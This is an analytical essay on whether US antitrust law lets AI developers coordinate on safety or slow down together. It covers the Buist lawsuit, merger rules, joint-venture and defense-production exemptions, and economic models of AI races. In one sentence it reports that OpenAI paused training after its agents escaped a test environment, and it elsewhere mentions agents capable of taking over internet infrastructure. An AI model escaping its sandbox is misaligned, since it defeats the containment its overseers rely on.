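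In the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for shared testing and standards, but it doesn't follow that they have much room to jointly limit how fast they develop AI.

To defend such a limit, developers would need to distinguish their case from the engineers', and Felstead sets out how they might try. The risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and widespread, and they fall largely on people who have no part in any transaction with an AI company. He thinks a court might therefore view a pause more favorably if it follows failed tests and has outside monitoring. Competition gives companies little reason to protect these people, because customers can pay for a safer chatbot for themselves but don't pay for the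 safety of billions of strangers.

This is a strong policy argument but a weaker legal one, because the engineers' case involved outsiders too. An unsafe bridge would have endangered people who had never hired an engineer. The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defence because it thought that Congress, not a judge, should decide when competition is too dangerous. That reasoning did not depend on how many people were in danger, so the greater scale of an AI catastrophe does not overcome it. A judge who feared such a catastrophe might look for a way around the precedent, perhaps by treating safety as part of the product's quality, but a developer's lawyers could hardly advise their client to rely on that.

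Antitrust experts disagree about how broadly the precedent applies. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, collected their anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*. One expert thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries had long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, saying that the engineers' case arguably forbids it and that antitrust agencies have no expertise in it. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. The Chamber gave no count of the answers, so they are better evidence of the range of views than of how common each view was.

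Developers face much less antitrust risk when they lobby together. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for something, even a law that would hurt their rivals. In the first case, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would burden trucking companies. The doctrine should protect the July open letter, as well as a joint request for an exemption or for a law that made every developer pause. Felstead notes that obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy either.

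The protection stops when companies themselves restrain trade to pressure the government. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would mean better representation, and the city gave in. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court still held their boycott illegal per se. Developers who stopped training together until Congress regulated AI would have a similar problem, although they would be giving up revenue instead of asking for more.

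### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, Stan reports.

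The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also trace its beginnings to the July letter, according to Huamani. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew of the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows that they went ahead anyway.

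The request for a waiver is weak evidence of guilt, since a person who asks permission may simply want to obey the law. A remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, is better evidence for the plaintiffs. Stan reports that on 15 September Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The telephone customers in *Twombly* had no evidence as strong as an executive's admission of direct contact. Its value depends on what the companies were working on, however, because if they were designing shared safety tests, they had not limited anybody's speed. Lehane's remark, as Stan reports it, also doesn't cover SpaceXAI, and the public evidence against that company is largely Musk's three-word post.

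The alleged agreement is also vague. The companies' leaders could agree that AI development should slow down without agreeing to limit their own work in any specific way. Their posts set no limit or date, and nobody has identified a model that any of the companies held back because of the others. The companies can also offer an innocent explanation, that the Hugging Face break-in frightened all of them at about the same time.

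The harm is hard to measure too. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). To collect damages, they would have to show which improvements they would otherwise have received and what those were worth, even though they sued within a week of the supposed agreement. They would also have to separate its effects from delays that a company imposed on itself. For example, Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a test environment. An injunction would be a more realistic goal, because the plaintiffs would need to show only that they are likely to suffer a loss.

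Sincere safety concerns may not help the companies. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not accuse them of faking those concerns. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies control its safety. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", an objection close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

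An earlier case about public statements suggests how one against the AI companies could go. In 2008, the airlines Delta and AirTran introduced fees for a first checked bag within about a week of each other. Shortly before, AirTran's chief executive had told investors on a call that the company was ready to charge the fee but would prefer to follow Delta. Passengers sued in 2009, and a judge let the case proceed in 2010. The airlines won in 2017, when the judge found too little evidence of an agreement, and won the appeal in 2018, nine years after the suit began. The AI companies' statements are more explicit than AirTran's about wanting a common pace, but less specific about what each company would do.

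By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling in *Buist*, no motion to dismiss it and no filing by the federal government, though the press often ignores routine filings. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in another California case, a federal judge dismissed subscribers' antitrust claim that Microsoft had harmed them by making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing, but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. That claim concerned a supplier's contract, so its dismissal is weak evidence of how a court would treat an alleged pact among rivals.

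### What an enforcer could win, and what an investigation could do

A federal enforcer would have a strong civil case against a signed agreement to limit training or delay releases. It could ask the court for an injunction without showing how much any customer had lost. Criminal charges would be possible but unlikely, because the companies would have acted openly in an area where the law is unsettled. The enforcer's case against companies for sharing an auditor would be much less certain. It would probably lose a challenge to joint testing or to a release standard set by an open, independent body. It could do little with the September statements unless the companies' private messages contained terms of an agreement.

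The FTC can also act against some invitations to collude that nobody accepted, because its own statute covers them. In 2004, the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to describe how his company and its only rival could end a price war. The rival did not accept, but in 2006 Valassis settled with the FTC and promised not to do it again. Felstead quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The FTC could argue that this conditional offer was also an invitation to collude. That case would be harder than the one against Valassis, because a slowdown, unlike a price increase, could plausibly benefit the public, and because Anthropic was also addressing governments and researchers.

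An investigation could deter developers from slowing down together even if the enforcer would lose in court. Both federal agencies can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before suing, without a judge's prior approval. The companies' lawyers would probably tell executives to stop discussing the pace of development with rivals, and might advise them to stop discussing safety as well. Private plaintiffs would take an interest in whatever the investigation uncovered. Felstead thinks the immediate question for a developer's chief lawyer is whether the company wants to spend years in litigation, even if it might win.

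A long investigation would help an enforcer who wanted development to stay fast. In September 2026, Amodei feared a disaster within six to twelve months, and antitrust investigations often take longer than that. If an agency closed its inquiry after eighteen months without bringing a case, the developers would have broken no law, but they might have missed the period when a joint pause would have been most useful.

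However, neither an investigation nor a victory in court would force a company to speed up. Under Section 1, a judge can forbid agreements between developers to slow down, but cannot order a developer to train a larger model.

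## Mergers, break-ups and exemptions as ways to set the pace

An official who wants developers to keep racing can act before they agree on a slowdown. Antitrust officials influence the number of independent developers by reviewing mergers and asking courts to break companies up. They can also grant or refuse rivals permission to work together. Refusing permission is the easiest of these, because an agency that leaves a request unanswered has nothing to prove in court.

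### Why a merger could end a race

In the payoff table for the imaginary developers A and B, each got 3 if both slowed and 2 if both raced, and a company racing alone got 4 while its rival got 1. If the two merge, the new company's owners collect both payoffs, which total 6 if both halves slow, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. The merged company therefore slows down without any contract or penalty. Its legal position also improves, because slowing down is now one company's decision about its own products rather than an agreement between rivals. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1.

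For the same reason, a merger would be the easiest way for OpenAI to keep its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that OpenAI has not defined which projects qualify or how anyone would measure their progress, so the clause may never take effect. But leading developers have raised the idea of a merger at least once, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board approached Anthropic days after dismissing Altman. Anthropic declined.

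Such a merger would have to survive Section 7 of the Clayton Act. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the squares. If five developers had shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, the total would be 2,250. Merging the second and third largest would add 1,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800. Even merging the two smallest developers would add 300 and trigger the presumption. The companies could try to rebut it, for example by showing that market shares in AI change too quickly to be a reliable measure of competition.

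Merging AI developers probably could not defend their deal by arguing that the combined company would be more careful. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to excuse an anticompetitive merger because it might be beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits". The Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers argued that their code of ethics protected public safety by banning competitive bidding. An agency could therefore use an ordinary merger case to block a deal meant to end a race.

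Even a merger that the agencies eventually clear would not slow AI development at first, because the two companies have to operate independently until the review ends, and a full investigation often takes about a year. Officials have lately been trying to shorten reviews. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* reports that lawyers at Paul Weiss see the Justice Department's new procedures as a commercially friendly departure from the previous administration's position. This suggests that the department is not trying to keep as many rivals as possible in every industry, though it could still treat AI differently.

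Blocking a merger does not guarantee speed either. Two companies that pooled their chips and researchers might go faster than they would separately, particularly if a third developer was still racing them. In some formal models of an AI race, extra competitors make the race more dangerous, but that does not mean they make it faster. A developer can also drop out of the race without merging. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid to license its models. Inflection survived as a company but stopped competing at the frontier.

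### Partnerships that stop short of a merger

Large technology companies have mostly invested in frontier developers rather than acquiring them. In January 2025, the FTC published a staff study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In each, a cloud provider invested billions of dollars in a developer, which committed to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud. The investors also got a share of revenue or profits, some rights to be consulted, and access to technical information unavailable to outsiders. The staff worried that such deals could make chips and skilled engineers scarcer for other developers, and make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch to another cloud. They did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal.

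Shishene Jing, who worked on the study while at the FTC, argues in ProMarket that the spending commitments in effect tied the investment to the investor's cloud service, which shut out cloud companies without the cash to make similar offers. OpenAI threatened antitrust action over requirements it thought too restrictive, although it later also signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

Newer deals connect direct competitors. Jing describes a $45 billion agreement, made in April, under which SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power while SpaceX's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. SpaceX might learn when Anthropic plans to train its next model, or gain leverage by threatening to slow the service. Jing also raises the opposite possibility, that SpaceX will compete less hard because it earns revenue from Anthropic's success. She has similar worries about Nvidia, which owns stakes in some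 developers and sells chips to nearly all of them, but she knows of no public evidence that it has favoured the ones it partly owns.

If Jing is right that such ties weaken rivalry, an agency could intensify the race by cutting them. But cutting them might also take away the money and chips that a smaller developer needs to stay in the race. American officials have more legal scope to try this than British ones, because Section 7 covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock. The UK's competition authority looked at the same three partnerships and concluded none qualified for merger review.

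### The Google search case

The Justice Department faced this trade-off in its case against Google. In August 2024, a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. That November, the department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies. The best-known was its stake in Anthropic, then about 14%. Anthropic objected, telling the court that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage.

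In March 2025, under the new administration, the department dropped its demand that Google sell the AI stakes and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. It said evidence from AI companies had raised a concern that a ban could have unintended consequences in an evolving field. It still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

This decision probably helped keep AI development fast, because it spared Anthropic a forced sale that might have made it harder to raise money. But it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. An agency that cared only about customers could also have worried about weakening one of OpenAI's strongest rivals, and it is unusual to punish a monopolist in a way that hurts its competitors. The timing is suggestive because the administration changed between the two proposals, but Anthropic also raised its objection in that period.

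In September 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He instead barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant and its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The final judgment of December 2025 lets Google keep paying to be the default but limits those contracts to one year, and it does not require Google to sell any AI stake. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

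Mehta included Gemini because he did not want Google to dominate AI products by the methods it had used in search. This may help rival developers reach customers and give them more reason to compete, but any effect on the pace of AI is a side effect of protecting competition. The Justice Department filed the case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed, and the final judgment came more than five years after the complaint. Wheeler and Baer (2025) call for a more forward-looking policy in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*. Under the present policy, a break-up would be far too slow for an official who wanted to change the pace of AI within a year or two.

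### The law on joint research and production

Permitting companies to cooperate can work much faster. Through the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, Congress protected joint research in 1984, joint production in 1993 and standards organisations in 2004. The chip makers' research consortium SEMATECH was an early user of the law.

Antitrust law still applies to a joint venture under the act, but on easier terms. A court must judge the venture by the rule of reason, even in a case under state law. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can collect only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers who each lost $60, the award would fall from $1.8 billion to about $600 million.

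The definition of a joint venture is broad. It includes theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of prototypes, production, and the exchange of research information. But Congress excluded most agreements about what the partners do outside the venture, with the following results for A and B:

| What A and B agree to do | Does the act protect it? |
|---|---|
| Train a model together | Yes |
| Test each other's models for dangerous capabilities | Yes |
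| Train their joint model more slowly | Probably, because that work belongs to the venture |
| Stop training other models separately | No, unless the venture needs the promise to protect its secrets |
| Train more models separately | No, with the same exception |
| Delay the release of their own existing products | No |

Congress therefore protected agreements to build together but not agreements to hold back. The difference is limited, however. The act's exclusions cover promises that "restrict or require" other research, so a pact to speed up gets no more protection than a pact to slow down. Joint safety research also qualifies as easily as joint work on a more powerful model. An agreement outside the act is judged under the ordinary antitrust rules, so it is not automatically illegal, though a court might still apply the per se rule to a pause.

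A single joint laboratory, which the table also suggests as a way round the problem, would not quite work. Even if A and B moved all their frontier research into it and ran it cautiously, they would slow down only if each also promised not to train a faster model on its own, and the act does not protect that promise.

The rules for standards organisations are slightly more favourable to restraint. Congress excluded agreements on prices and on dividing markets from this part of the act, but not standards that delay a product. An organisation that published a safety test for new models could therefore keep its protection even if the test held up every release for months. To qualify, it must be open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and work by consensus. Participating companies that stand to benefit commercially still face triple damages.

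### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

A stronger form of protection already exists in section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It gives companies a defence against both civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws. The president can use it without asking Congress for anything new, so it is the closest thing in existing law to the waiver that Amodei requested. The process has four main steps:

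1. The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programmes.
2. An official acting for the president gets the attorney general's approval to consult companies, issues rules for the process and invites them to meetings. A federal official chairs each meeting, the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and the chair sends them a verbatim transcript.
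3. The official certifies that the resulting agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find in writing that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The companies carry out the agreement under active government supervision. It expires after five years unless officials renew it, and they can change or end it at any time.

A company that relies on this defence has to prove that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law.

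Nobody seems to have used section 708 for an agreement to hold a technology back. Its heading refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the FTC describes the agreements as a way to solve production and distribution problems. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) discusses the section's use in the COVID-19 response, when the government wanted more medical supplies.

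But the operative text is broader than the heading. It allows agreements "to help provide for the national defense" and does not require them to increase production. It did until 2009, when Congress replaced a passage about expanding productive capacity beyond civilian needs with the words "national defense", according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act defines that term broadly enough to include preparing for national emergencies.

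A president who took Amodei's warning seriously could therefore argue that agents able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure threaten national defence, and that developers need a supervised agreement on when to train stronger ones. An opponent would cite the heading and seventy years of practice. The president would have the better argument, because courts give a heading little weight when the text beneath it is clear, and Congress removed the reference to expansion.

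The text of the 1984 act favors building over restraint, but section 708 does so only in its heading and customary use. Officials who want speed do not need that asymmetry, because section 708 has no effect until a president decides to use it, and the attorney general can refuse the necessary finding.

### Letters and guidelines

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2000, it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. A favourable letter makes a federal case unlikely, but the department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. Companies also have to disclose their plans in detail to a department that might prosecute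 them, which may be why Felstead calls the procedure "more onerous" than general guidance.

There is now little general guidance on collaboration among competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.

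The old guidelines included "safety zones", or types of collaboration that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered joint research if at least three other independent companies or groups were able and willing to do similar work. Two AI developers could have used it to study safety together while three rivals worked separately. But the zone would have stopped applying once fewer than three such rivals remained outside the collaboration, and it never covered agreements that are illegal per se. Restoring it would help small research projects but do almost nothing for a slowdown, which works better the more developers take part.

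On 23 February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. The Justice Department asked the public which topics, technologies and business models needed guidance. It gave joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, information sharing and labour collaborations as examples, but did not mention AI safety. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, said the previous administration had withdrawn the old guidelines "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses in the dark.

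The agencies later extended the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They were still working on the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the update should address. Several wanted the agencies to restore the safety zones. By early December, news outlets had reported no draft.

There is an innocent explanation for this delay, though it could also be useful to officials who want developers to stay wary of one another. The inquiry began before the July letter, covers every industry, and came from officials who had complained about the lack of guidance. They have also sounded fairly open-minded about AI. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" as long as they did not weaken enforcement against unlawful collaboration,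 according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that, after Amodei's essay, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. A better test will be whether the final guidelines discuss joint safety work, now that the companies have asked about it so publicly.

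### The White House Accord

While the agencies were considering general rules, the White House brought the companies together to make voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Amodei thinks the accord calls for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

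None of the reported commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. They fit the part of Amodei's September plan that raised the fewest antitrust problems. The accord shows that the administration is willing to coordinate rivals on safety when the pace of development is not at issue. Officials who want AI to advance quickly would probably do this, but so would officials who are simply following antitrust law.

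The companies could not add a speed limit to the accord on their own without risking antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to raise petrol prices partly by arguing that federal officials had known about it and gone along. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not used the formal approval procedure Congress had set out. A president's signature on a voluntary accord is more than tacit approval, but it does not make the accord a section 708 agreement.

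### Five proposed remedies

The proposals for helping developers cooperate differ in whether they could limit the speed of development and in whose consent they need. Consent matters more for the hypothesis, because an official who wants a race can block any proposal that needs their approval.

| Proposal | Could it limit speed? | Who could still sue? | Who must approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow waiver | Only if Congress covered limits as well as talks | Nobody over the conduct it covered, if Congress also overrode state law | Congress and the president |
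| Agency guidance | Probably not | States, customers and a later administration | The Justice Department and the FTC |
| Supervised talks under section 708 | Possibly | Anyone, but the companies would have a defence | The president and the attorney general |
| Standards body | Indirectly, through its tests | Anyone, but the body itself would get the rule of reason | No official |
| Binding legal duty | Yes | Nobody, over obeying it | Congress and the president |

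*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. In July, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff proposed a bill that would exempt developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

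Felstead suggests a similar exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors warn one another about cyber threats. That model would not help with pacing, because Congress made clear that the act does not permit competitors to exchange "information regarding future competitive planning", which would surely include a developer's training schedule. He also suggests amending the joint-venture statute to protect output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, such as a pause after the discovery of a dangerous capability, subject to a time limit and outside review. This is the only one of his proposals that would directly protect a coordinated pause.

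The usual objection is that companies would use an exemption to protect themselves from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company has an interest in a rule that stops rivals from overtaking it. Felstead's triggers would reduce this danger, since a developer could not invoke them just because a rival was catching up, but someone would still have to decide when a capability was dangerous enough to meet them.

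Most experts on the Chamber of Commerce's panel preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can correct a bad law, and that guidance is further removed from direct political influence. But because guidance is easy to withdraw, developers planning a safety project over several years could lose it partway through, as businesses lost the 2000 guidelines in the last weeks of the previous administration. Another expert wanted business review letters for AI safety but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". Guidance also cannot make a per se violation legal, so it would mainly help with testing and research, where the legal risk is already low.

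**Supervised talks.** In September, Amodei wanted the government to mediate discussions among the companies, or at least allow them. Hanley and Rao, who oppose the exemption, also want structured safety talks, as a stopgap until what they call real leadership arrives in Washington. The best reason to prefer supervised talks to private ones is that a government chair and a transcript would make it much harder for companies to move from discussing dangerous capabilities to discussing prices.

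Smaller developers might still distrust them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed an earlier federal framework for frontier models, and that smaller and open-source developers feared it would entrench "government-approved" closed models. Section 708 partly addresses this by requiring participants to be reasonably representative of the industry. But it also lets officials close meetings on sensitive subjects, which would include much of any discussion about dangerous AI capabilities.

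**A standards body.** One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns within existing law. This is the hardest remedy for officials to obstruct, because developers and outside experts could start one immediately. But to avoid looking like a cartel, the body would have to let members ignore its standard, and a developer that wanted to win the race could do so. Consensus is also slow, and if members need a year to agree on a test, the models it was written for may be obsolete by then.

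A law requiring every developer to slow down would remove the antitrust problem of developers agreeing to do so, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. One of the Chamber's experts, who opposed any exemption, thought advance regulation was the best policy because the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also favour starting with domestic regulation, though they describe their proposals as tentative.

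Amodei moved in this direction in November. His outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a broader power to control the pace of frontier AI development. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

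The antitrust risk of the speed limit depends on its legal form. Anthropic can wait 14 days on its own without any risk. If it persuaded OpenAI and Google to promise the same wait, a plaintiff could call the promise an output restriction, even though each company would be doing the same thing as if it had chosen to wait alone. If Congress required all three to wait, the risk would disappear. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 suggests that Anthropic will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too, though a company might have other reasons to start with a short trial.

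Critics of a binding duty argue that it would favour companies large enough to afford compliance, or let China catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply to the second objection that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that depend on copying, but a developer close to the frontier would lose less, so the argument gets weaker as Chinese developers improve.

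The larger obstacle is political. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a bill, but the president could veto it. If he did, developers that wanted to slow down together would still have to ask the executive branch for permission.

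## Whether more competition makes AI development faster and more dangerous

An official who blocks a merger or refuses an antitrust exemption to keep AI development fast assumes that competing developers move faster than a single developer would, or than they would under an agreement with each other. Most of the evidence on this assumption, and on whether the extra speed is dangerous, comes from economic models. These models are good for explaining why companies would hurry but much less reliable for estimating how much faster they would go.

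### Patent races

Economists studied this problem long before AI, by looking at companies that compete to patent the same invention. Suppose a patent is worth $1 billion and two drug companies have each budgeted $100 million for research, which gives each an even chance of winning it. If one spends another $100 million and its chance rises to 70%, the extra spending raises its expected winnings by $200 million. The other company then does the same, so the odds return to even and both have doubled their spending. The drug probably arrives sooner, which is good for patients, but the companies would have made more money by agreeing to keep to their original budgets.

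In two economic models, more competition makes an invention arrive sooner, but its effect on each company's spending depends on when companies pay for research. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that they pay in one lump at the start. Each company then spends less as the number of competitors grows, because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner because more companies are looking for it. Lee and Wilde (1980) assumed instead that companies pay as they go and stop when one of them wins, and in that case each spends more.

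The loser of a patent race loses money, but in models of an AI race, a careless winner can also cause a disaster for everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The more careful the winner was, the smaller the chance of a disaster.

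Suppose that skill adds at most one point to a team's score, that dropping every precaution also adds one point, and that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the chance is zero with two teams, because both take every precaution, but still 60% with five.

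Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception. When skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can make the race safer. For example, if skill can add five points and the teams consider losing half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

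This model has no calendar, so it can show that rivals become less careful but not that AI arrives sooner.

### Gan's racing hurdle

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both the speed and the danger of AI development during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. More capability research shortens the takeoff period, leaving less time to learn about safety before the most dangerous models appear.

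A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that finish early are more likely to win it. Every developer also keeps a smaller amount whether or not it wins.

Each developer therefore has to decide whether another month of delay is worth it. Gan defines a developer's "hurdle" as the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade it to wait, measured as a percentage of cumulative hazard per month of delay. For small risks, this is nearly the same as percentage points of probability. For large risks, the same reduction in hazard lowers the probability by less. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a reduction of 8.3% on this scale lowers it only to about 73%.

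For racing developers the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term, Nr, comes from the cost of waiting. N is the number of developers, here three, and r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, which is what a developer loses by getting its money a month later. A developer that slows down alone bears the full cost of its delay but removes only a third of the danger that would disappear if all three slowed. It will therefore wait only if the benefit of a general slowdown is at least three times that cost, or 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%.

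The second term, κ(N − 1)π, comes from the contest for the prize:

- κ (kappa) is the value of a head start. Gan sets it at 0.075, which means that each month's lead improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%. A lead of a year multiplies them by about 2.5.
- N − 1 is the number of rivals from which a developer can take the prize, here two.
- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, here one half. (It has nothing to do with circles.)

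Multiplying 0.075 by 2 and by one half gives 7.5%. The whole hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

If a common rule makes every developer move at the same pace, none can gain on another, so the contest term disappears. Each month of delay also reduces the danger by the full amount, so the first term shrinks to r. The hurdle is then 0.25%. Together, the three developers would accept a month's delay that cut the hazard by 0.3%, but when racing they refuse one that would cut it by 8%.

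| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Two racing developers** | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **Three racing developers** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four racing developers** | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, two developers do far less research than four, but their takeoff period is less than twice as long. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer has many more chips by the time it reaches the hard part.

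These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from an illustrative scenario by Lifland and colleagues, who favour slowing AI down. Gan also assumes that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to match. The row for three developers is therefore an input, not independent evidence that real developers race that hard. The rows for two and four are results, but they depend on the same κ. If a head start were worth half as much, three developers would spend only 8% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

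The row for four developers is the least believable, because they spend 95% on capability research and 5% on safety, which leaves nothing for their customers. This is possible in the model only because Gan leaves out customer revenue.

Racing has a smaller effect if the estimated danger is lower, but the effect does not disappear. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Under the same 25% assumption, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the rule.

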